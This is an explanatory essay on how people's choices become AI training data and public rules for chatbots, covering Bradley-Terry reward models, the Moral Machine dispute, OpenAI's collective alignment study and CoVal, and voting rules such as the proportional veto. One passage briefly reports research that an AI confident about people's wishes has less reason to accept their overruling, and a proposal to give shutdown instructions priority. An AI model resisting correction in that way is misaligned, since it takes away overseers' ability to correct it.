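Developers usually turn people's choices between replies into training data with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each reply a single number, the reward r, and predicts the chance that a person will choose reply A over reply B:

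P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) traces the approach to early work on comparative judgments by Thurstone, Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry, who assumed that people have a true preference and report it with some error. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and a popular alternative, direct preference optimization, are based on the same formula.

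Every reply has a finite reward, so any two replies differ by a finite amount. Suppose the reward is 0.3 for each point of warmth plus 0.6 for each point of candour. Two extra points of warmth then make up for the loss of one point of candour. Real reward models are neural networks, so this exchange rate varies from one reply to another, but they still score all replies on a single scale. Everyone whose choices go into the data helps to set the rate, including people who think these values shouldn't be traded against each other.

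Suppose a form makes Clara choose, so she tosses a coin between the plain and gentle replies, and again between the plain and improved gentle replies. She picks the improved gentle reply over the original gentle one nine times out of ten. No set of rewards can fit these answers, because the coin tosses require all three rewards to be equal and the last comparison requires a gap of about 2.2. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit puts the plain reply's reward halfway between those of the two gentle replies, about 0.58 from each. The fitted model then predicts that Clara will choose the improved gentle reply over the plain one 64% of the time. It also implies that going from gentle to plain is worth half as much to her as cutting a clumsy sentence, which is far from her view.

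*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a more general version of this point. People forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days, so a system learning from their choices will take them to be irrational. This mistake affects safety as well as accuracy, because in the situations the paper models, an AI system that is sure what a person wants and considers her irrational has less reason to let her overrule it.

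If someone has lexical priorities and always chooses the more candid reply, the best-fitting score gap is infinite. In practice, though, developers pool data from many people. If one person in ten always chooses candour and the other nine always choose warmth, the gap is about 2.2 in favour of warmth, the same as if all ten chose warmth 90% of the time. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers can't tell from pairwise choices which types of people are in a mixed group, and need rankings of at least three replies to find out.

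The formula also uses only differences between rewards. Adding the same amount to every reply's reward leaves its predictions unchanged, so the model cannot represent the judgment that all the available replies are unacceptable.

### The Moral Machine dispute

The best-known argument over forced choices concerns self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) used an online game in which a car's brakes fail and someone has to die. Players chose between two outcomes, one if the car swerved and one if it didn't. Each session had 13 accidents. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, whether the victims were human, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

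The researchers estimated the effect of each factor by averaging over all the others. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The researchers also found weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Players had no button for saying that a car should ignore these traits.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people would choose equal treatment if given the option. They recruited samples from the United States and Britain that roughly matched each population, and randomly assigned people to two versions of a questionnaire. In one, 1,129 people had to choose which of two groups the car should kill. In the other, 1,223 people could also answer that the car should treat the two groups' lives equally. The forced version reproduced the Moral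 Machine's results, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it for men and women.

People might have picked the third option because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans that reworded the option to say the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people would rather allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, than one that also considered who the victims were.

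In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine team agreed that players had no explicit way to ask for equal treatment, but argued that those who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. The team also thought the wording of the third option made it too attractive, since the car could equally be said to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". For half of the questions, the less flattering wording in the second study had reduced the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points.

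Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from after the 13 accidents, when players could adjust a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the most common position was equality for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for age, the number of lives, obeying the law, or humans against animals. The results of the two methods clearly differed only on social status. Players had favoured high-status characters in the game but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

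The slider data are good evidence that many people really want to save the young, although about 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's main study chose to treat people equally regardless of age. But each slider started at a position estimated from the player's own forced choices, which may have discouraged some players from moving it to the middle. The players had also volunteered for a game about whom to kill, which would put off many people who reject such choices.

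Both teams' evidence indicates that most people don't want cars to take sex or social status into account, yet forced choices produced a preference. An average can show a preference even when most players ignore the factor. If 90% of players pay no attention to sex and 10% always save women, the estimated effect is a 10-point preference for women. An organiser who reads that number as the public's view would be mistaking a small minority's preference for a general one.

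### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's August 2025 study gave participants a partial way to reject the options. Around a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States. All had to read English but could write their explanations in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.

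A model wrote three of the four replies to each request, to represent different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. For each request, participants went through the same steps:

1. They flagged any reply they considered unacceptable and explained why.
2. They ranked the four replies by personal preference, with a reason.
3. They ranked them again by what would be best for the world, with another reason.
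4. They said how important the request was, how likely they were to ask something similar, and whether it had a single correct answer.
5. They rated criteria for a good reply and could write their own.

Participants could rank replies as tied but could not skip the rankings. All 18,384 published assessments contain both rankings, and 4,901 of them flag at least one reply.

OpenAI compared the rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the company's Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is based on the order of the replies, so a participant who thought all four were unacceptable could still count as agreeing with the specification.

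OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged differences in behaviour "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". Participants did not have to say, for example, how much neutrality they would give up for more guidance. An analyst would have to infer any such tradeoff from the rankings.

Some refusals may also have disappeared when the researchers cleaned the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, and their example of a contradiction is "be neutral and take a position on one side". A model can't be scored against that instruction, so removing it is reasonable. But someone who wanted both and declined to choose could have written it.

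### A participant who rejected every reply

One of the invented users asks whether people should stop eating beef. Reply A lists environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and leaves the decision to the individual. Reply B defends freedom of choice, reply C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and reply D argues that people should definitely stop.

One participant flagged all four replies as unacceptable, explaining that "we all deserve good things". They then gave the personal ranking B>C=D>A, because the replies tried to stop people from eating things they love. None of the other 13 people who assessed this request flagged A or B, and none ranked A last.

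Rejecting every option is consistent with saying which is least bad. Another participant judged four replies to a user who wanted to keep women out of an engineering forum. The participant flagged all four but ranked D highest because it at least avoided open bigotry.

The beef assessment is harder to defend. Someone who objects to pressure on people's diets has little reason to flag reply B, which makes the same objection, or to rank a defence of beef level with a demand to give it up. The participant also gave the same personal ranking, B>C=D>A, for the engineering forum and for a question about immigration. The researchers assigned the letters at random for each request, so there is no sensible reason to prefer certain letters.

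There is also some evidence that the participant was paying attention. Their reasons were on topic and consistent with putting B first, and their ranking for the world was different, with D last. They flagged only A on the engineering forum, so they didn't flag everything automatically. Still, haste or a misunderstanding of the flag seems more likely to me than a principled refusal.

On the engineering forum, five of the 14 participants flagged all four replies, all of which helped the user exclude women. Three of the five then tied everything in both rankings. The flags clearly show that participants wanted a reply the researchers hadn't offered. The tied rankings alone would suggest that those three didn't care which reply the chatbot sent.

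The simplest way for organisers to tell refusal from inattention is to show a request again with the letters labelling the replies shuffled. A careful participant will give roughly the same answer to the same replies, while a careless one may repeat the same letters. Organisers could also check attention without judging opinions by asking questions unrelated to the subject, as Bigman and Gray did. Their main study excluded 647 people who failed checks such as setting three sliders to specified values.

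Software can also point out a possible contradiction during the session. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators received a warning, which they could dismiss, if, for example, they preferred the only reply they had marked as leaking sensitive information or spent less than 90 seconds on an item. A similar warning in OpenAI's study could have let participants correct a flag they had set by mistake or confirm one they meant.

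Interviews would reveal more but take longer. For *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), researchers watched five computer science students think aloud while ranking replies from OpenAI's dataset, in sessions of an hour or more. Such sessions would be impractical for 1,000 people but not for a few dozen who had flagged everything.

Organisers could also ask participants what an acceptable reply would look like. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a workflow in which experts label replies great, acceptable or unacceptable, and experts write a better reply to any request that has an unacceptable one. If a participant rejects four replies but accepts a fifth, the problem was the set of replies first offered. A participant who rejects every mixture of the two values may be refusing the trade-off itself.

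### Protest responses in environmental valuation

Economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades in *contingent valuation* surveys, where they ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as the protection of a wetland. Some people answer zero because they can't afford to pay or don't care about the wetland. Others give *protest responses*, answering zero or refusing to answer because they object to putting a price on nature or think that the polluter should pay.

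Researchers usually identify protest responses by asking people who answer zero for their reason. The analyst decides which reasons count as protest, and studies differ on borderline cases such as "I already pay enough tax". In *Determinants of Protest Responses in Environmental Valuation* (2010), Jürgen Meyerhoff and Ulf Liebe reviewed a large number of surveys and found that protesters made up a little under a fifth of respondents on average, though the share varied widely. In 2006, they had found that people who offered money often held some of the same objections, which a follow-up question put only to those who answered zero would miss.

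Analysts commonly drop protest responses before calculating an average. Suppose 200 households answer a survey about a wetland: 120 offer an average of €30, another 40 give a genuine zero, and the remaining 40 protest. The average is €18 if the analyst counts the protests as zeros and €22.50 if the analyst drops them. If protection costs €20 per household, the wetland is worth protecting only if the analyst drops the protests.

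Neither figure represents the protesters well. Counting them as zeros groups some of the people who care most about the wetland with those who care least. Dropping them means assuming they would have paid about as much as everyone else, and nobody knows whether that is true. In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation* (1995), Clive Spash and Nick Hanley found that about a quarter of their respondents refused to accept any loss of biodiversity in return for other benefits. No sum of money would be an accurate answer for these people.

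An organiser who removes participants for flagging every chatbot reply risks making the data look cleaner, and the participants more willing to compromise, than they really were. Reporting the result with and without the refusers, along with their number and reasons, would at least let readers see how much the result depends on them.

### Must people who refuse be made to choose?

An organiser might defend forced choices by arguing that every reply a model sends settles a trade-off, and that the public should settle it rather than the company. On this view, participants who refuse must be made to choose.

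Nearly every reply a chatbot gives settles a trade-off, since even silence favours some values over others. But a chatbot can sometimes pass the choice to the user by asking whether they want comfort or a frank opinion. Many people want that kind of flexibility. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an AI system in their own words. People often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two replies can't record. Some people who seem to refuse a trade-off may be giving conditional answers of this kind.

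A chatbot also doesn't need a general rule for weighing one value against another in order to reply. If it chooses between the gentle and plain replies at random, it settles that one case without taking a position on how much warmth matters. An observer could calculate a weighting from thousands of such choices, but nobody would have endorsed it.

The claim that the public should settle the matter is stronger, since otherwise the developer's staff will. But the public can reach a decision without an answer from every member, just as an election can produce a winner when some voters leave the ballot blank. If only a few people refuse, the rest can supply the weights. If half refuse, the public has not agreed on a rate, and forcing an answer would hide this. Wang makes the related point that choice data doesn't show whether a person already preferred an option, picked it arbitrarily, or came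 to prefer it after deliberation.

Someone has to decide what the chatbot says, but it doesn't follow that each participant must say how much of one value they would give up for another. It still makes sense to ask people who refuse which option they find least bad, because the chatbot may well send one of them. OpenAI's participants could reject a reply before ranking it, which is better than a forced choice alone. It would be better still if they could decline to rank, and if analysts kept the rejections together with the rankings.

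Wang doubts that an "incommensurable" answer option would work, because ordinary respondents can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. This is a fair objection to the technical term, but an option such as "Both matter, and I won't choose between them" requires much less of respondents. Organisers could then apply the small-improvement test to a sample of those who select it.

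### Recording a refusal as a constraint

A developer can use a refusal by treating it as a limit on what the chatbot may do. In the example of the four replies about the sister, suppose warmth counts twice as much as candour. The comforting reply wins with 21 points, ahead of the gentle one with 19. Suppose a participant then says that the chatbot must never claim to know something it doesn't, and that the comforting reply breaks this rule by assuring the user that his sister is just busy. Removing that reply makes the gentle one the winner. The limit protects a minimum of candour and still lets the developer weigh the two values when comparing the remaining replies. If candour had lexical priority instead, the blunt reply would win and warmth would count for nothing.

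Clara's refusal should be recorded differently, because she hasn't ruled anything out. An analyst could record a range of weights for her instead of a single one. Wang suggests something similar for AI agents, using several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently and treating one option as preferred only if every model scores it higher. Suppose Clara accepts any weight on warmth between 45% and 55%, with the rest on candour. The gentle reply beats the comforting and blunt ones at both ends of that range, while the gentle and plain replies each win at one end. Her answer therefore eliminates the comforting and blunt replies but leaves open the choice between gentle and plain, which she declined to make.

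A constraint can also leave several options open. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "treat them equally" rules out deciding by age or sex but still allows a car to choose at random, alternate or stay on course. When they offered people different rules of this kind, staying on course was the most attractive. The refusers in the Moral Machine dispute therefore still had views on what the car should do, once someone asked them a question they could accept.

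Constraints become hard to satisfy when many people set them. If each participant independently has a one in ten chance of ruling out a given reply, the chance that nobody rules it out is 23% with 14 participants and about three in 100,000 with 100. In the beef example, one participant, who may have been careless, would have ruled out all four replies.

Requiring a minimum number of objections would help. If it took a fifth of participants to remove a reply, the beef question would keep A and B, and the engineering forum would keep none. The second result is useful because it shows that the developer needs to write a reply that declines the request. But the threshold turns an absolute prohibition into something more like a vote, and a person who said "never" will see the chatbot do what she ruled out if too few others object.

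Criteria can also contradict one another. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, Hitzig and colleagues report one criterion against adding religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another in favour of explaining the Islamic context. Their full set has so many conflicts that often no reply could reasonably satisfy every criterion. Their condensed set avoids this by keeping only a few highly rated criteria that fit together.

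Prohibitions are easier to combine than duties. A chatbot can obey any number of rules about what it must never say by declining to answer, unless another rule requires it to answer. Baron and Spranca's finding that people tend to attach protected values to actions suggests that many refusals to trade off values will be prohibitions. But one participant may insist that the chatbot never give medical advice, and another that it never turn away a user in distress.

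Developers can then rank the constraints themselves. Benavoli and colleagues propose this for shutdown, where an instruction to stop would take lexical priority over whatever task the system is doing. Such a ranking needs no exchange rate, so some people who refuse to give a number may be willing to say which rule comes first. Someone who holds both rules sacred may also refuse to rank them. The developer will still have to choose what the chatbot says to the person in distress, but has no grounds for attributing that choice to a respondent who refused to make it.

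## Minority dissent under different aggregation rules

Agnes wants the chatbot for lonely people to be candid. Her view is easier to record than Clara's because she accepts the question and her answer shows what she meant. How much her answer affects the result depends on how many people agree with her and on the aggregation rule.

Suppose 100 people rank four draft rules for the chatbot:

- a: always comfort the user
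- b: comfort the user, but don't hide bad news
- c: give bad news first, kindly
- d: give bad news first, bluntly

| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | a | b | c | d |
| 30 | d | c | b | a |

Agnes is one of the thirty.

### Majority vote, Borda count and averaging

In a majority vote, each voter names a favourite, and an option wins if more than half name it. With 100 voters, rule a wins by 70 to 30. Any 51 voters who share a favourite are certain to get it, and the other 49 have no guarantee.

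The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. Rule a gets 210 points, b gets 170, c gets 130 and d gets 90, so a wins again. The thirty can get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. If they put b first and keep a last, b gets 230 points and beats a. But the seventy can prevent this by putting b last, so misreporting is not guaranteed to work.

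Averaging uses ratings instead of ranks. On a scale from −10 to 10, say the seventy rate option a at 8 and option b at 6, while the thirty rate a at −3 and b at 1. The averages are 4.7 for a and 4.5 for b. If the thirty lower their rating of a from −3 to −4, its average falls to 4.4 and b wins. The seventy can then lower their rating of b from 6 to 5, so that a wins again. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that methods based on strength of preference may be open to this kind of overstatement.

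Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, distinguish between excluding a minority's input, as majority voting can do, and weakening it, as averaging does. They object to either only when the disagreement is relevant to the task. Agnes's disagreement with the majority is relevant because it is about what the chatbot should do.

### Group-aware consensus

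Polis's group-aware consensus score multiplies agreement rates across opinion groups and requires a separate vote on each rule. Suppose the seventy agree with a and b, the thirty agree with d, c and (reluctantly) b, and Polis puts them in separate groups. Rule b then scores 0.96, a scores 0.03, and c and d each score 0.01.

This is a good result for the thirty, but it depends on the software recognising them as a group. If it puts all 100 people in one group, the score for a rises from 0.03 to 0.70. The size of a recognised group hardly matters. If only ten people opposed a, and the software gave them their own group, the score would still be only 0.08.

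If the thirty also refuse to agree with b, no rule scores above 0.03. The public's constitution would then contain nothing on the matter, and the developer would have to settle it another way.

### Proportional representation of statements

An organiser can also publish several statements and give each camp its share of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this with a language model. The model uses what participants have written to predict how they would rate new statements and to draft statements that a given set of participants would like.

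The output is a *slate* of k statements representing n people. The process builds it one statement at a time:

1. Find a statement and a bloc of about n/k people such that the least satisfied person in the bloc rates the statement as highly as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate and set those people aside.
3. Repeat with everyone who is left until the slate has k statements.

If the model's predictions and drafts are perfect, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that people can be matched to statements in blocs of nearly equal size without ignoring any large, united group. A group is ignored if all its members rate some possible statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level. Only groups of at least n/k people have this protection, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements on the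 slate.

With 100 people and a slate of ten statements, the cut-off is ten people. If the four draft rules are the only statements available, the slate contains rule a seven times and rule d three times. The thirty are guaranteed this protection in any slate of four or more statements, but in a slate of three, a group would need 34 members.

Repeating opinions in a slate of statements shows readers how large each camp is. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In its example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side satisfies a weaker standard but suggests an even split. The paper's balanced version gives nine tenths of the words to the majority's opinion.

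A slate represents Agnes well, but it does not determine what the chatbot will do. If the company has to choose one rule, it still needs another method.

### Proportional veto

The economist Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto in 1981. As *Policy Aggregation* (2024) puts the idea, x% of the people should be able to veto x% of the alternatives. A group blocks an option if all its members prefer a large enough set of other options. For a group of t people out of n, and a set of s options out of m, the condition is:

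s/m > 1 − t/n

To block an option, the thirty must therefore all prefer the same options to it, and those must make up more than 70% of all the options. For the seventy, the threshold is more than 30%.

| Rule | Group | Share of options the group prefers | Share needed to block | Does the group block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | The thirty | 75% | More than 70% | Yes |
| b | The thirty | 50% | More than 70% | No |
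| b | The seventy | 25% | More than 30% | No |
| c | The seventy | 50% | More than 30% | Yes |
| d | The seventy | 75% | More than 30% | Yes |

Only b is left. Mixed groups can't block it either, because the two camps have no option in common that they prefer to b.

The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that no group of voters can block. According to *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026), Moulin showed that the core always contains at least one option when the list of options is finite. The core excludes any option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, because all the voters together can block it.

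One way to find a winner is *veto by consumption*. Each rule starts with 100 units, and everyone removes one unit a minute from whichever remaining rule they like least. The seventy start on d and the thirty on a. After about 86 seconds, d is gone and a has lost 43 units. After another 86 seconds, c is gone and a has 14 units left. The seventy then turn to b, but half a minute later the thirty remove the last of rule a, and b wins with 67 units left.

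The seventy get their second choice instead of their first, and the thirty get their third instead of their last.

### A fifth option

So far the thirty have had to rank four ways of running the chatbot, though some of them may think, like Emil, that no company should sell it at all. Suppose there is also a fifth option, "deploy none of these", and the thirty rank it first and the seventy rank it last.

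| Aggregation rule | What a minority can count on | Result with four options | Result with the fifth option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | a | a |
| Borda count | Nothing | a | a |
| Averaging | Some effect on the average | a or b, depending on the ratings | a or b, depending on the ratings |
| Group-aware consensus | A low score for anything a recognised group rejects | b, if the thirty agree with it | b, if the thirty agree with it |
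| Slate of ten statements | Fair representation for any united group of ten | a seven times, d three times | a seven times, "none" three times |
| Proportional veto | Power to block a share of the options | b | b |

Adding "none" to the original four options lets the rankings show that thirty people would rather have no chatbot. "None" still loses under every rule that has to pick one winner. Under the proportional veto, the other seventy can block it if they prefer at least 30% of the options to it, and they prefer 80%.

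Under the proportional veto, 21 of the 100 people would be enough to block "none", so opponents of the technology can lose even when they are in the majority. Suppose 60 people put "none" first and rank the rest d, c, b, a, while the other 40 hold the opposite ranking. A majority vote would stop the launch. Under the proportional veto, the 40 block "none", the 60 block a and b, and the company launches with c or d.

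This is odd if "none" is a different kind of choice from the others. Whether to launch is a yes-or-no question, and c and d answer the later question of how to do it. An organiser could first hold a separate vote on whether to launch, and use the veto only if the answer is yes.

### Exaggeration, cost and the status quo

A veto depends on what people rank near the bottom, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their dislikes. Suppose the thirty are moderates who rank the four rules b, a, c, d, while the seventy keep their original ranking. If everyone ranks honestly, nobody blocks a or b, so the two tie. If the thirty pretend that a is their last choice, they block it and b wins. But if the seventy respond by pretending that b is their last choice, each group blocks the other's favourite and c wins, although all 100 people prefer both a and b to c.

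Exaggeration can also backfire. In the original example, the thirty might rank b last in the hope of getting c. That would block b, but they could then no longer block a, the rule they like least, and it would win.

The moderates gain by removing a rival from a tie. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) left open whether "optimistic" manipulation of the core, by people who assume ties will be broken in their favor, is possible. Either way, a strategist needs to know a lot about how others will rank the options, which is a good reason not to publish running totals.

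The veto also has a drawback when the majority cares more. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, measures this drawback by treating people and options as points in space, with options further from a person being worse for them. A voting rule's *distortion* is the largest possible ratio of people's total distance from the winner to their total distance from the best option. No rule that uses only rankings and makes no random choices can guarantee a distortion below 3.

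Put a, b, c and d at equal steps along a line, with the seventy standing at a and the thirty at d. The total distance from all one hundred people is 90 steps to a and 130 to b, so b, the veto's choice, is 44% worse. If the seventy instead stood almost halfway between a and b, they would still rank the rules in the same order, but the totals would be about 125 for a and 95 for b, making the veto's choice better. Rankings alone are therefore not enough to tell which case applies.

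Organisers can also adjust the strength of the veto. In *k-approval veto*, an option counts for more in the blocking test if more voters have it among their top k choices. At k = 1 only first places count, which favours large groups. When k equals the number of options, they all count equally and the method becomes the proportional veto. Applying Rossi's results to the four rules gives the following:

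| k | Winner | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 3 |
| 2 | a | 5 |
| 3 | b | 7 |
| 4 (proportional veto) | b | 7 |

For the proportional veto, the worst case is 2m − 1 with m options, which rises as options are added. These limits are for the least favourable arrangement of voters that fits the rankings, and the loss should be much smaller in ordinary disagreements. The thirty get nothing from the two settings with the lower limits, so in this example an organiser can't have both the better guarantee and the compromise.

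Another common objection is that vetoes entrench the status quo. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy generally becomes harder to change as more actors gain the power to block it. The usual historical example is the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, where a single member could stop all legislation.

The proportional veto avoids that outcome because some option always survives and the current rule is treated like any other option. If d were already in force, the seventy could still block it. The objection holds when the organiser keeps the current rule whenever someone blocks a change, since thirty people could then keep d against the wishes of seventy. Group-aware consensus is closer to this case, because a statement that one group rejects stays out of the constitution and the model keeps doing whatever the rest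 of its training has taught it.

### The Habermas Machine

Except for the slate method, which can draft new statements, these rules choose among existing options. A dissenter may do better by getting one rewritten. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine rewrites statements in response to criticism. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

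Participants typically worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to one another. For each question:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and kept the winner. It did this several times to produce a short list.
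3. The participants ranked the short list themselves, which settled the first group statement.
4. Each person privately wrote a critique of that statement.
5. The system drafted revised statements using the critiques, and the participants ranked those.
6. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one.

In one experiment, 75 participants were trained to act as mediators and promised a bonus if their group liked their statements. Groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critiques. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the machine's and the mediators' statements included the minority's view.

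The critiques improved the statements. In the three main groups of participants, people chose the revised version over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because it came after more work, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a machine that wasn't given them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

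To see whose views the statements represented, the researchers converted the text into numbers and placed each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the proposal. The minority made up 29% of a group on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority.

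If the four chatbot rules are evenly spaced from a to d, a weight of 0.29 or 0.36 for the thirty would put the group statement close to b. The proportional veto ends up there too, but here the drafting produces the compromise. A particular dissenter also can't infer much from an average weight of 0.36 about what will happen in her own group.

Participants' opinions moved toward the initial majority more often than toward the initial minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Some dissenters may have found the other side's reasons convincing, while others may have just given way. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of the discussions.

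The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the country's population. The participants met for three one-hour sessions without hearing from experts. The share wanting fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

### A veto inside the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine combines rankings with the *Schulze method*. If one statement beats each of the others head to head, this method always picks it, so it would choose rule a over the objections of the thirty. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue that this makes the method the wrong tool for finding common ground. They accept that minorities influenced the statements on average, but want a guarantee that holds in every discussion. They propose that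 the system use a rule that always picks from the proportional veto core, or at least restrict its choice to the core.

The guarantee depends on the number of statements. According to Chooi and colleagues, the system drafts 16 statements to find each winner, and the participants rank a short list of four. In a group of five, a lone dissenter has 20% of the votes and can block a statement only if she prefers more than 80% of the list to it. On a list of four, she can prefer at most 75%, so she can't block anything. Two dissenters together could block one statement. With 16 statements, a lone dissenter could block her bottom three, but at that stage the model is predicting her rankings, so her veto would depend on how accurate those predictions are.

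The contents of the list matter as much as its length. Suppose the company adds a reworded copy of rule a to the original four. The seventy rank a first, then the copy, then b, c and d, and the thirty hold the reverse ranking. The thirty can still block a, but they can't block the copy because they prefer only 60% of the list to it. The seventy can now block b because they prefer 40% of the list to it. The copy wins, so the thirty gain nothing from blocking a.

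Tessler and colleagues used the Schulze method partly because it resists such copies. Chooi and colleagues deal with them by giving each statement a weight equal to the probability that a chosen source, such as a language model, would produce it. If a and its copy share a quarter of the total weight and b, c and d have a quarter each, the thirty can block both versions of a, and b wins again.

Chooi and colleagues also argue that resistance to copies can do harm. Suppose a language model drafts 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. If a slim majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method picks it, because it treats the 99 summaries much like a single option. Under the proportional veto, any group with more than 1% of the votes can block the insult if all its members rank it last. This is a strong case for the veto, but the veto gives a great deal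 of power to whoever chooses the source of the statements. Chooi and colleagues say the source must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

The researchers tested several rules on simulated people. For each of six political topics, a language model played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements on each person's behalf. The voting rules used only 20 people's rankings of 20 statements. The researchers scored each winner by its *critical epsilon*, the smallest amount by which they would have to raise the blocking threshold so that no group could block it. A score of zero means that no group can block the winner. In the chatbot example, b scores 0, a scores 0.05, c scores 0.20 and d scores 0.45.

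| Method | Average for abortion | Average for healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 |
| Most first places | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Counting only first choices did worse than picking a statement at random. The Schulze method did much worse than the veto rule, but its averages were still low, so this experiment gives little reason to think it often overrides a minority badly. The argument for the veto is mainly about the occasional bad case. The rules came out in the same order on rankings from real elections and surveys.

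Language models that wrote a common-ground statement themselves also did fairly well with a mixed population, but much worse when all the simulated voters were conservatives. In that case, a model that knew only that the topic was abortion averaged 0.28, and one that also saw descriptions of 20 voters averaged 0.11. Veto by consumption stayed at about 0.001. Letting a chatbot write the compromise without a vote is therefore risky, particularly for a community with unusual views.

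### Conflicting criteria in CoVal

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, published in January 2026, shows what happens to dissent when researchers condense public input into a short list. Hitzig and colleagues cleaned the criteria that participants had rated or written, which left about 15,000 for 986 requests, and released them in two forms.

CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria, including contradictory ones, and averages 15 per request. CoVal-core keeps at most four. To build it, the researchers used language models and human reviewers to rewrite every criterion so that its weight was positive, merge those that said the same thing, and pick the highest-rated ones that were compatible.

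The first step can turn a minority's criterion into its opposite. Suppose seventy people rate "give bad news bluntly" at −8 and thirty rate it at 8. The average is −3.2, so the criterion is rewritten as something like "do not give bad news bluntly". If this version is one of the final four, the list will prohibit what the thirty supported. In CoVal-full, a reader can see from the individual ratings that thirty people supported the original criterion.

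Participants disagreed over whether a response to the request about polygyny in Senegal should include religious context, and CoVal-core contains neither side's criterion. It also omits a call to point out patriarchal power dynamics, but keeps a milder criterion about gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

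A lone dissenter can have a large effect on scores from the full set. Participants never saw the criteria that others had added, so each added criterion had only one rating, its author's. Under the scoring formula, a criterion that its author rates 10 contributes 10 points before scaling, the same as a criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average. This protects careless views as much as unusual ones.

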